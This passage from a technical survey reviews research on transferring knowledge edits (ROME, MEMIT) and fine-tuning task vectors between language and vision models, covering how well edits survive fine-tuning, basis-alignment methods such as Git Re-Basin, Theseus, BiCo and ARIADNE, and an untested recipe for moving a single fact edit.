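Sweeney checked the premise by matching residual coordinates between public models and their descendants. In the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B, every coordinate matched the one with the same number. The same was true for two versions of TinyLlama with further pretraining, one on mathematics and code and the other on Chinese. The lowest share of coordinates that matched by number was 96.2%, between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained further on mathematics.

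The match is specific enough to identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, matched its parent on 100% of coordinates and its next closest relative on 91.5%. It matched Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run, on 0.2% of coordinates, about three of 1,536.

A coordinate can keep its position from one model to the next and still take very different values on the same text. Coordinate 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B resembles coordinate 12 of its Math version more than any other coordinate, but the median correlation between matched coordinates in the two models was only 0.30.

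These figures describe the residual stream, the value side of an edit. There is less evidence on the hidden units, which supply the keys. Sweeney fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B with relabelled hidden units, then tried to match those units to the original's by comparing activations. The method correctly matched 76% of units after 200 training steps and 31% after 1,500. Training had not moved the units, so the failures mean that the units' activations had become hard to recognise, at least from the text sample used.

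### An adapter that transfers in one direction

Sweeney also trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on each of the two Qwen models, again to classify film reviews, and copied each adapter unchanged into the other model. The adapter from Math raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but the adapter from the base model raised Math's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654, or about 21 more correct classifications out of 872 sentences.

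A better change of basis did not help. With a fitted permutation, signed permutation or orthogonal map, accuracy was between 0.833 and 0.845 in the first direction and between 0.649 and 0.653 in the second. A shared basis is therefore not enough for an update to transfer. The gain of 0.024 in Math is smaller than the gain of 0.097 that an adapter kept in the scrambled copy of Qwen, although the two experiments used different numerical precision and baselines.

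The low correlation between the models can't explain the asymmetry by itself, because it is the same in both directions. Steering vectors for positive sentiment showed hardly any asymmetry. Copied unchanged, they had 69% of a fresh vector's effect from base to Math and 65% from Math to base. This suggests that the sentiment directions in the residual stream survive about equally well both ways, and that the asymmetry comes from the adapters or from how each model responds to them. For example, the base model's adapter may rely on features that mathematical training weakened. The asymmetry could also be due to chance, since there was only one adapter for each model.

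A ROME edit might behave differently from the adapters, which changed attention weights. ROME's column factor acts like a steering vector, so about two thirds of its effect might survive transfer between these models if the row factor still responded to the right subject.

### Edits after fine-tuning

Researchers have tested ROME and MEMIT within a lineage by editing a model, fine-tuning it on unrelated data and checking whether the edit still works. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did this for 50 CounterFact edits, inserting them one at a time with ROME and ten at a time with MEMIT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL in four ways: on web text, other CounterFact statements, film review classification and instruction following. They removed training text that mentioned the edited facts. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts the model had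 learned before the edit.

When Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction tuning on Llama3-8B, 37.4% of ROME edits survived, compared with 82.4% of the model's original facts. Edits from MALMEN, which trains a separate network to compute weight changes, survived almost as often as the original facts, at 81.5%. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT edits survived less often than ROME edits.

One edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from "Microsoft" to "Apple". The probability of "Apple" was 0.992 after the edit, 0.297 after 0.4 passes through the web text and 0.049 after 1.2 passes. The model's top answer became "Intel" instead of returning to "Microsoft", which suggests the edited value still led to a technology company but no longer to a particular one.

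In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND (another method that uses a trained network) on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the fine-tuning used multiple-choice questions about common sense. The table shows some of their success rates for MEMIT edits on zsRE, where an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

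| Model and number of edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1,000 | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning erases more edits than LoRA on average, but the effect of full fine-tuning differed sharply between models. It left MEMIT edits almost intact in the two GPT models and destroyed most of them in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. With 1,000 edits to Llama 2, LoRA reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.2% to 50.5%.

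Both studies also fine-tuned only some of the layers. When Wen and Zhang trained only the layers of GPT-2 XL above layer 40, far above the edit, the edited facts survived just as well as the original ones. When they trained five neighbouring layers at a time, the edits degraded most if those layers were centred on the edited layer.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama 2. The success rate of 100 edits was 98% after they trained all layers and 72% after they froze the edited ones. This comparison looks unreliable because the paper's all-layer scores for 100 and 1,000 edits, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to its main results for GPT-2 XL under DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Its main results for Llama 2 are between 48% and 66%. Compared with those Llama 2 results, freezing the edited layers preserved more edits, which agrees with Wen and Zhang.

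Even so, success fell from 96% to 72% while the edited layers stayed frozen. Freezing preserved AlphaEdit's edited matrix, so the drop must come from changes in other layers, either the lower ones that produce the keys or the higher ones that use the values.

### Editing before or after fine-tuning

Copying an edit from a base model into its fine-tuned descendant reverses the order of these experiments. Let $\theta$ be all the base model's weights, $\Delta$ the edit, and $F(\theta)$ the total change that fine-tuning makes when it starts from $\theta$. The two orders give

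$$\theta+\Delta+F(\theta+\Delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta+F(\theta)+\Delta$$

The first model is edited and then fine-tuned, while the second is fine-tuned and then given a copy of the edit. They are identical only if the edit doesn't affect what fine-tuning does to the weights. For example, if the edit places the Eiffel Tower outside Paris and the training text says it is in Paris, fine-tuning the edited model works against the edit. A model fine-tuned before the edit has no such error to correct, so its $F$ doesn't include that correction.

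The two results should be closer when the training text is unrelated and the edit is small. Retention rates may then roughly predict how well a copied edit would work, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

In both orders the edit has to work with keys that have changed. Suppose the tower's key was $k_*$ when ROME computed the edit and is $k_*+\delta$ in the fine-tuned model. With $u=C^{-1}k_*$ as before, the edit now applies at strength

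$$\frac{u^T(k_*+\delta)}{u^Tk_*}=1+\frac{u^T\delta}{u^Tk_*}$$

Dividing by $C$ can turn $u$ far from the key. If their cosine is 0.1, changing the key along $u$ by only a tenth of its length can double the edit's strength or cancel it. A change of the same size in a random direction would affect the strength far less. This may be one reason edits are more fragile than facts learned in pretraining, although neither study measured it.

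It could also explain why AlphaEdit does worse, since its projection confines edits to directions that the preserved facts hardly use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite these directions without penalty because they don't affect the fine-tuning loss. But a gradient step on $W$ is built from the keys of the training text, so it changes $W$ little in directions those keys don't use. Changes to the keys seem at least as likely a cause.

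### Updates copied into models with further training

No one appears to have published an experiment that computes a ROME or MEMIT edit on a base model and adds it to a separately fine-tuned descendant. Despite its title, *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025) fine-tunes a model on new facts, then adds a scaled-down and pruned version of the change back to the same base model. The closest tests use larger updates from ordinary fine-tuning.

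Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B for seven tasks. They then trained the original Mistral further on a general instruction dataset and added the old adapters unchanged. The old adapters worked almost as well as newly trained ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the further-trained model scored 87.5% alone, 90.2% with the old adapter and 90.7% with a newly trained one. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the corresponding scores were 75.1%, 85.0% and 86.1%.

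Khan and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't hold up. They show that the difference between the old and fresh adapters is tiny compared with the model's weights, and conclude that it can be ignored. But fine-tuning changes are also tiny compared with the weights, so the same reasoning would imply that the adapters themselves can be ignored. Their evidence is therefore the accuracies, which come from a model whose further training was itself a rank-64 LoRA update.

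Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, copied whole task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus base weights). Adding the instruction-tuning vector from Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model raised its score on an instruction-following test from 36.4 to 83.3, compared with 80.5 for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. Such a large gain without any correction to the vector suggests that the two base models share most of their basis.

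### Drift during one training run

Shared ancestry helps less when much more training separates two models. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from a single pretraining run of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on mathematics problems, and added each resulting task vector to the other checkpoints. The run had a long first stage on web text and a short second stage on higher-quality and scientific data. The table shows the final checkpoint's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

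| Source of the task vector | GSM8K score of the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| First stage, step 300,000 | 19.6 |
| First stage, step 600,000 | 17.3 |
| End of first stage, step 929,000 | 70.3 |
| Middle of second stage | 77.1 |
| The final checkpoint itself | 75.5 |

A vector from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as fresh fine-tuning, but vectors from the two oldest checkpoints did severe damage. Lin and colleagues found that transfer works best when the two checkpoints are linearly connected, meaning that blends of their weights work about as well as the checkpoints themselves.

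A drifting basis is probably only part of the explanation. The vector from step 600,000 raised the score at the end of the first stage from 24.4 to 39.8, despite 329,000 steps of further training. Another 6,000 steps later, in the second stage, the same vector lowered the score from 64.5 to 25.9. The basis is unlikely to have drifted much in those 6,000 steps, but the model had become far better at mathematics, and the old vector may have disrupted what it had just learned.

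McCann measured drift in the residual stream directly by comparing step 3,000 of one Pythia-70m run with its last step, 143,000. A sparse autoencoder trained on one of these checkpoints had an explained variance of 0.907 on that checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A fitted rotation raised the second figure to 0.73.

The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the 32 found between seeds. The trace formula given earlier gives a trace of about 371, so a random direction and its rotated version have an average cosine of $371/512\approx0.72$, compared with nearly zero between seeds. The early checkpoint therefore still shares much of its basis with the final model, even though an uncorrected autoencoder fails.

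The score after rotation is also lower than the 0.85 to 0.99 that McCann found between finished models from different seeds. At step 3,000 the model had completed only 2% of its training, so the two checkpoints probably differ more in what they compute than two finished models do. In the bracket-reading toy model, drift was much smaller late in training. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the copied autoencoders still scored between 0.90 and 0.95 without rotation.

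## Experiments that move weight updates between models

The most direct test would be to compute the Eiffel Tower edit on one model, add the resulting matrix to an independently trained model, with or without a change of basis, and check what location the second model gives for the tower. A literature search found no published experiment of this kind for ROME or MEMIT. *ALOE* (2026), which introduces a new editing method, includes an "address-transfer study" on Llama and Qwen models, but its set-up lists ROME and MEMIT as competing methods, not as sources of edits to transfer.

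The available evidence comes from fine-tuning. When a new base model comes out, everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the work, so several groups have tried to transfer task vectors between base models. A task vector follows the same transformation law as an edit, but it is larger and more spread out. ROME adds the product of one column and one row to a single matrix, while fine-tuning usually changes most of a network's matrices over thousands of steps. Researchers also score task vectors on thousands of test examples, so a transfer can partly succeed if the map carries some of the vector's many directions correctly. A ROME edit has only one output direction, which has to make the target model answer "Rome" to a particular question.

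### Plain copying between vision models

Most of these experiments use CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A CLIP model classifies a picture by comparing its vector for the picture with its vectors for the names of the possible classes, so it can attempt a new task without further training. The OpenCLIP project has released many CLIP models with the same design but different training images, which researchers can use as pairs of independently trained models. The usual benchmark has eight datasets, including satellite photographs, traffic signs, house numbers and car models. Unless stated otherwise, the gains and losses below are percentage-point changes in average accuracy relative to the unmodified target.

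Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, copied task vectors between two ViT-B/16 models, one trained on the DataComp-XL image collection and the other on LAION-2B. This lowered the target's average accuracy from 62.2% to 54.2%. Fine-tuning the target directly raised it to 92.9%.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain copying gained 0.28 points for the same pair. The two results probably differ because Son and colleagues added the update at full strength, while Rinaldi and colleagues multiplied it by a factor chosen on labelled validation images. If a copied update does harm, choosing the factor this way leads to a small one, and the harm disappears. Both results indicate that copying transfers almost nothing useful at any strength.

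Son and colleagues also compared the two models' activations. The models largely agreed on which images resembled one another, but the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same image was extremely low at every depth. Aligning the vectors with a Procrustes fit raised the cosine similarity substantially. Sweeney found the same pattern between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but Son and colleagues found it in vision models, where they had also tried to copy a weight update from one model to the other and failed.

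### Matching units by permutation

The oldest of these corrections reorders one model's units to match the other's. It comes from Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed to merge whole models, and Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, describe how it works. Git Re-Basin looks only at the weights. If row $i$ of a matrix in A resembles row $j$ of the same matrix in B, the two units probably do similar work. Reordering a layer's units also reorders the inputs of the next layer, so the permutations $P_l$ have to fit together, and the method tries to maximise

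$$\sum_l \big\langle W^B_l,\; P_l\,W^A_l\,P_{l-1}^T\big\rangle$$

where the brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the products. Finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard. Git Re-Basin therefore holds all but one fixed, solves for that one as an ordinary matching problem, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes.

Git Re-Basin worked on simpler networks, but transformers add two difficulties. Attention heads compute separately, so a permutation that treats them as one matrix can mix rows from different heads and change what the model computes. Residual connections also add each layer's output to its input, so both must be in the same order. TransFusion, proposed by Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, first pairs whole heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which don't depend on row or column order. It then reorders units only within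 each pair.

TransFusion allows a new permutation of the residual stream after every attention or MLP layer and inserts a matching permutation into the skip connection around that layer, which keeps the rearranged A equivalent to the original. But an ordinary transformer has no permutations on its skip connections, and B uses the same basis for its residual stream throughout. A correct map into B would therefore need a single permutation for the whole stream, a constraint that TransFusion does not impose.

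The TransFusion paper moved task vectors at full strength from a ViT-B/16 trained on CommonPool to one trained on DataComp. Averaged over four datasets, plain copying lost 8.8 points, Git Re-Basin gained 0.4 and TransFusion gained 2.5. A second test used CLIP's text encoders and reused the classifier trained with the source model. Averaged over four language tasks, copying lost 2.8 points and TransFusion gained 4.6, from a starting score close to chance. Later papers measured TransFusion gains of only 1.1 to 1.6 points for transfers between the DataComp-XL and LAION-2B models.

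So a permutation mostly prevents damage. CLIP's vision models use LayerNorm, which doesn't permit flipping individual signs, so the lack of sign flips can't explain the small gains. More likely, no permutation closely matches two independently trained models, as the comparisons of residual streams and of hidden units in GPT-2 showed.

### Filtering by the target's gradient

GradFix, which Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport across Pre-Trained Models*, doesn't try to match the two bases. It computes the gradient $g$ of the target's loss on a few labelled examples and keeps an entry $\tau_i$ of the source's task vector only if adding it would lower that loss:

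$$\hat\tau_i=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\tau_i & \text{if }\tau_i\text{ and }-g_i\text{ have the same sign}\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With several examples, the method estimates the sign of $g_i$ from each one and uses the majority sign. If the estimated signs are right, a small enough update of this kind cannot raise the loss.

The unmodified LAION-2B model averaged 54.4% accuracy on five datasets. Copying weight updates directly from the DataComp-XL model raised this to 54.8%, while transferring them with GradFix, using one labelled image per class, raised it to 64.5%. Fine-tuning the LAION-2B model on those same images reached 59.9%.

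Little of this gain may come from the source. If the bases are unrelated, about half the entries of $\tau$ will agree in sign with the target's gradient by chance. The mask keeps those entries, so the update is a step down the target's own gradient with step sizes taken from the source. The paper's comparison of masks fits this reading. Forcing every entry to take the sign from the target's gradient gave 64.2%, nearly the same as discarding the entries that disagreed, while random signs gave 54.5%. Taking the signs from the target's true task vector and keeping the source's sizes raised accuracy to 92.9%, close to the 94.7% from full fine-tuning. The signs therefore contain nearly all the useful information, and they come from the target. Shuffling the source's entries before applying the mask would show whether the source contributes anything.

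GradFix's language test is limited in a different way, because its two models are related. It moved task vectors from Google's T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, which is derived from T5 v1.1. The average score was 43.5% before the transfer, 42.1% after copying the vectors, and 58.5% after GradFix with 50 labelled examples per class. Unrelated bases are therefore an unlikely reason that copying failed.

### Rotating both sides of the update

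The transformation law requires a map for a layer's outputs and another for its inputs. If both are orthogonal, the inverse of $T$ is its transpose, and the transported update is

$$\hat\Delta_B=Q\,\Delta_A\,T^T$$

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, moved updates to attention matrices from a ViT-B/32 trained on YFCC100M to one trained on LAION-400M. The target model scored 51.8% on eight datasets without the update, 51.5% with the update copied unchanged, and 71.9% with the update rotated. With LoRA updates, it scored 51.9% when they were copied unchanged and 69.9% when they were rotated.

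These results, which look like the best for such a simple correction, depended on labelled data. Kawamoto and colleagues trained the rotations by gradient descent on the target's classification loss, using 100 labelled images from each dataset. Fine-tuning the target on the same data reached 72.9%. Each rotation has hundreds of thousands of free parameters, so training may have learned the task by adjusting the rotation rather than by transferring what the source had learned. The method also applies one rotation to both sides of each matrix. An attention matrix connects the residual stream to the internal space of the heads, and those have unrelated bases, so the law would require two different maps. One map was enough, which makes it more likely that the results came from the labelled data.

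Theseus, from Rinaldi and colleagues' 2026 paper on different architectures, avoids this problem by fitting the maps without labels. It runs the same images through both base models, records the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, and makes a Procrustes fit for each side. The fit has a closed formula. If the columns of $X_A$ and $X_B$ are the two models' vectors for the same pieces of the same images, a singular value decomposition gives

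$$X_BX_A^T=U\Sigma V^T,\qquad T=UV^T$$

The same formula works when B is wider than A. Then $T$ is a tall matrix that maps A's space into B's without changing lengths or angles.

They tested this on a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and a wider variant trained on LAION-400M. Padding the source's update with zeros to match the target's dimensions lost 0.3 points. Theseus gained 5.8 points when the maps were fitted on one batch of 32 images and 10.7 with fifty batches, while fine-tuning the target gained 31.6. Passing a random update through the maps fitted on one batch gained only 0.4, which shows that something specific to the source's update reached the target. The experiments with GradFix and trained rotations lack this control. The method still relied slightly on labels, because they chose the update's strength on validation data.

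Theseus's published gains of 11.1 to 15.2 points for the DataComp-XL and LAION-2B pair are probably too high. Three of the eight baseline accuracies in that comparison (cars, handwritten digits and scenes) match those of the wider LAION-400M model almost exactly, and are lower than the ones Son and colleagues measured for the LAION-2B model. On the other five datasets, the average gain with one example per class is 10.0 points, the same as GradFix's.

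Son and colleagues changed how to fit the output side. For a linear layer with input $x$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $g\,x^T$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. A task vector built by plain gradient descent is therefore a sum of such products:

$$\Delta_A=-\sum_t\eta_t\,g_t\,x_t^T$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Their method, BiCo, fits $T$ to the inputs $x$, as Theseus does, but fits $Q$ to the gradients $g$. If B were an exact relabelling of A, outputs and output gradients would turn by the same orthogonal $Q$ and the two methods would agree. Independently trained models are not exact relabellings, and no single rotation can match everything. Fitting to gradients favours the output directions that affect the loss.

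BiCo's experiments also test the two sides of the update separately. The table shows average accuracy for the DataComp-XL to LAION-2B pair. Methods that fit maps use 100 images to do so.

| Correction to the copied update | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No update added | 62.2% |
| None (plain copy) | 54.2% |
| Input side only | 61.2% |
| Output side only, fitted to gradients | 70.5% |
| Both sides, fitted to activations (Theseus) | 69.0% |
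| Both sides, outputs fitted to gradients (BiCo) | 79.7% |

In the worked example with three hidden activations, correcting one side was not enough. Here, correcting only the input side removes most of the damage but still leaves the target slightly worse than before the update. Correcting only the output side works better than the theory suggests, since the update should then respond to the wrong inputs. This is possibly because part of the input is the same for all images, so even a scrambled update adds a roughly constant vector to the output, and a constant shift in the right direction can improve a classifier.

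BiCo's gradients come from labelled examples of the task, and those labels may explain some of its advantage over Theseus. Sending a random update through BiCo's maps would help test this.

Some evidence also comes from separately trained language models. Son and colleagues moved encoder updates from T5-3B to T5-Large and trained a new linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder. With 50 examples, accuracy averaged 54.7% for the unmodified encoder, 60.6% with Theseus and 67.0% with BiCo. With 200 examples, BiCo's gain shrank to 5.0 points. The transported update made the encoder's vectors easier to classify, but the test didn't require the model to produce an answer by itself, which it must do after a fact edit.

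### Moving whole weights, or training on mapped activations

In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) transferred a large language model's weights, rather than an update, to a small one. Their method correlates every coordinate of one model with every coordinate of the other and computes soft matchings, in which each coordinate can have several weighted partners. It applies these matchings to both sides of the large model's weight matrices and blends the result into the small model's most active units.

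A 1-billion-parameter Malaysian model improved from 42.3% to 46.2% on the humanities part of a Malay knowledge test, before any further training, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the source. A Thai model's score on a mathematics test rose from 0.50 to 0.64, but average scores rose only from 38.4% to 39.2% on Indonesian tests and stayed at about 46% on medical ones. The size of the source made little difference. After some extra training of the target, the Malay humanities score was 47.7% with a 1-billion-parameter source and 48.8% with the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model's extra knowledge can explain only part of the improvement. The matching treats a correlation of −1 as the worst match, though in Llama's RMSNorm architecture it may mean the same coordinate with its sign flipped.

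*Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemAlign, which moves activations from the source model and then trains the target to follow them, layer by layer. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in a model's final vector space, computed from the output matrix. SemAlign describes a source vector by its similarity to these word directions and rebuilds it from the same words' directions in the target, so it doesn't need a Procrustes fit. This requires a shared vocabulary, so the experiments stayed within the Llama 2 family. Because the target is trained, the results can't show whether a finished matrix would transfer.

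### Refitting the effect on the target

*From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer across Heterogeneous Transformers* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIADNE, a method that transfers the effect of fine-tuning instead of the update matrix itself. ARIADNE measures how fine-tuning changed the source model's residual stream, translates that change into the target's basis, and computes a new matrix that produces it in the target. It requires the source model before and after fine-tuning, the target model, and a small set of calibration inputs.

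It starts by pairing layers according to relative depth. If the source has $D_s$ layers and the target $D_t$, counted from zero, then target layer $j$ learns from source layer

$$\pi(j)=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{j\,(D_s-1)}{D_t-1}\right)$$

A Procrustes fit on both models before fine-tuning then gives an orthogonal map $Q_j$ from the source's residual stream to the target's at the paired layers. For each calibration token, ARIADNE subtracts the original source's residual vector from the fine-tuned source's and applies $Q_j$ to the difference. The result is the desired change in the target's residual vector, and these changes form the columns of a matrix $R$.

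Now ARIADNE records the target's own hidden activations for the same tokens, just before the output projection of the MLP layer. These are keys in the sense that ROME uses the term. With the keys as the columns of $K$, it looks for an update that turns each key into the desired change and stays small. Leaving aside a constant offset, which ARIADNE also fits in models that have one, it minimises

$$\|\Delta K-R\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

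This is ridge regression, and its solution is

$$\Delta=R\,K^T\big(KK^T+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

ARIADNE sets $\lambda$ from the average size of the keys. It solves this problem separately for each layer and adds all the updates to the target at the end.

The source model's basis does not affect the outcome. Rotating its residual stream by an orthogonal matrix $O$ changes the fitted map to $Q_jO^T$, so the two rotations cancel and $R$ stays the same. The calculation does not use the source model's hidden units, so there is no key map $T$ to find.

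The main test moved task vectors from a 12-layer ViT-B/16 to a 24-layer ViT-L/14, both trained on DataComp-XL. With ten calibration batches, ARIADNE raised average accuracy from 73.9% to 84.5%, roughly half the improvement that fine-tuning gives a model of this kind. In the opposite direction, ARIADNE gained 12.0 points, while BiCo gained 1.1 and Theseus gained nothing. From the smaller model to the larger, ARIADNE took 53 seconds per task, while BiCo and Theseus each took about half an hour.

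Three papers have now tested this pair of designs, and the older methods did worse each time someone else ran them, or the same group ran them again:

| Gain from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, as measured by | Theseus | BiCo | ARIADNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinaldi and colleagues (Theseus paper) | +6.61 | not tested | not tested |
| Son and colleagues | +1.99 | +10.22 | not tested |
| Rinaldi and colleagues (ARIADNE paper) | +1.72 | +3.18 | +10.68 |

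The second row corrects an arithmetic error. Son and colleagues give the target's baseline as 70.29%, but the eight accuracies they list average 72.96%, which lowers BiCo's gain from 12.89 to 10.22 points. The three papers used different calibration samples and different ways of choosing the update's strength, and Theseus and BiCo also need a rule for matching 12 layers to 24. Theseus originally matched them by inserting averaged layers into the source, which reduced the source's classification accuracy to 8.5%. ARIADNE's figure has not been independently tested and may also shrink.

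ARIADNE's controls are more informative than its ranking. Replacing the fitted $Q_j$ with a random map gave 73.9% accuracy, the same as the unmodified target. The calibration images, the regression and the choice of strength therefore produce no gain by themselves, and the whole effect depends on mapping the source's changes to the right directions in the target. Using an unconstrained linear map instead of the Procrustes map lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, which agrees with Alpman and Altun's finding that rotations transfer probes better. Making the target reproduce the fine-tuned source's absolute activations, instead of the change in them, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points.

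The choice of layers mattered less. Pairing each target layer with the next or previous source layer reduced the gain by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and pairing early layers with late ones still left a gain of about 3.5 points.

The tasks behind this average had very different results. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 58.6% to 84.2% on traffic signs, but it stayed at 93.02% on car models for every amount of calibration data. The likely reason is that no positive strength helped on car models during validation, so the strength was set to zero.

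Results in language models were mixed. Rinaldi and colleagues moved instruction tuning from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. ARIADNE raised the score on an instruction-following test from 25.4 to 43.5, while Theseus and BiCo each raised it by about 7 points. The researchers also moved mathematical training from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, Theseus lost 0.97 points, BiCo lost 0.59 and ARIADNE gained 1.15. ARIADNE's gain is about 15 of the test's roughly 1,300 questions and could be due to chance. All these models come from the Qwen2.5 family, and ARIADNE has no published test between families.

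### The link to MEMIT

ARIADNE's solution has the same form as MEMIT's, which was

$$\Delta=R\,K^T\big(KK^T+C_0\big)^{-1}$$

In both, $K$ holds keys measured in the model that receives the update, and $R$ holds the changes wanted in the residual stream. The difference is that ARIADNE penalises every entry of $\Delta$ equally, while MEMIT penalises changes to the outputs for ordinary text, which $C_0$ summarises. Unlike ROME, neither method requires the new outputs to match their targets exactly.

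MEMIT accounts for updates to earlier layers by giving each layer a share of the remaining gap and measuring the keys again after every update. ARIADNE fits each layer as if the others had no update, but its target for each layer is the total change in the residual stream up to that point, including earlier layers' contributions. The combined change can therefore be larger than the source model's. Choosing the overall strength on validation data presumably corrects for much of this excess.

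### An untested recipe for one fact

The comparison with MEMIT suggests how to move a single fact. Nobody appears to have tried the following recipe. Suppose someone has edited model A with ROME and wants the same edit in an independently trained model B. As Sun and colleagues point out, the row factor of ROME's update depends only on the subject's key and the second-moment matrix, and anyone can measure both on B. So one can discard A's row factor and carry over only the column factor, which contains what to write:

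1. Choose a layer in B, and fit an orthogonal map $Q$ from A's residual stream after the edited layer to B's stream after the chosen one, using ordinary text.
2. Translate the change that A's edit writes, which gives $\hat r=Q\,(v_*-W_Ak_*)$.
3. Measure B's own key $k_B$ for "Eiffel Tower", averaged over prefixes as in ROME, and B's own second-moment matrix $C_B$.
4. Put these into ROME's formula:

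$$\hat\Delta_B=\frac{\hat r\,(C_B^{-1}k_B)^T}{k_B^TC_B^{-1}k_B}$$

If B were an exact relabelling of A, its measurements would be $k_B=Tk_*$ and $C_B=TC_AT^T$. Substituting them into the formula gives $Q\Delta_AT^{-1}$, the transported matrix from the transformation law, without having to find $T$. For several facts at once, one can put the translated changes into the columns of $R$ and use MEMIT's formula with B's keys and B's $C_0$.

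The recipe removes every error on the key side. Multiplying $\hat\Delta_B$ by $k_B$ gives exactly $\hat r$, so the edit applies to the tower at full strength, whereas a plain copy in GPT-2 XL was roughly estimated to apply at about one eightieth of that. The edit also avoids the directions that ordinary text uses heavily in B, rather than those it uses heavily in A. The recipe works when the models have different numbers of hidden units, and a rectangular $Q$ can handle different residual stream widths.

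An imperfect $Q$ is the most obvious remaining error. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the best orthogonal map gave an overall cosine of about 0.57. At that accuracy, multiplying the translated vector by 1.75 would restore its full push towards "Rome", but the part pointing elsewhere would then be 1.44 times as long as the intended edit. The cosine for a particular fact may be higher or lower, because a Procrustes fit reflects all the text used to make it, and the difference between "in Rome" and "in Paris" is a small part of a residual vector. Fitting $Q$ to gradients might help, as it did for BiCo and for a variant of ARIADNE that gained 12.6 points instead of 10.7. However, someone who computes gradients through B for this fact could run ROME's own search there instead.

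Even with an accurate map, B's later layers may not respond as A's did. ROME fitted $v_*$ to the layers above the edit in A, so $v_*$ may depend on peculiarities of those layers. The column factor is also a difference between a new value and an old one, so transferring it relies on B's chosen layer contributing something like A's old value. B may retrieve the tower's location mostly from other layers. ARIADNE lost 8.1 points with absolute activations, which suggests that transferring the difference is still safer than transferring $v_*$ itself.

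Transferring an edit also requires choosing a layer in B. ROME edits layer 17 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. By relative depth, this corresponds to layer 10 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 11 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, but the standard setting for both models is layer 5. ARIADNE tolerated small shifts because it updates all the layers and can make up in one for what it misses in another, which a one-layer edit cannot do. Using the layer already known to work in B seems wiser than matching relative depth, although $Q$ would then have to connect different stages of processing.

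As a quick first check, one could run ROME on both models for a few hundred facts and measure the cosine between each column factor translated from A and the one ROME finds on B for the same fact. This does not require adding any transported edit to B. ROME's search can stop at different vectors on different runs, so the fair baseline is the cosine between the column factors from two separate searches on B for the same fact.

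The full experiment would compare four edits to B on the same facts: A's matrix copied unchanged, the recipe with a random $Q$, the recipe with the fitted $Q$, and a fresh ROME edit. The random $Q$ is essential because it separates a successful translation from the effect of adding any vector at the tower's key. The recipe has little practical use for editing a single fact. It needs access to B's weights and activations, and it skips only the search for $v_*$ in a ROME edit that takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

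## Knowledge editing for several models at once

The simplest way to add the same new fact to several models without copying matrices between them is to edit each model separately. Two systems from 2025, MindBridge and OnceEdit, instead store the facts in a small separate model and connect it to each large one.

### What re-editing costs

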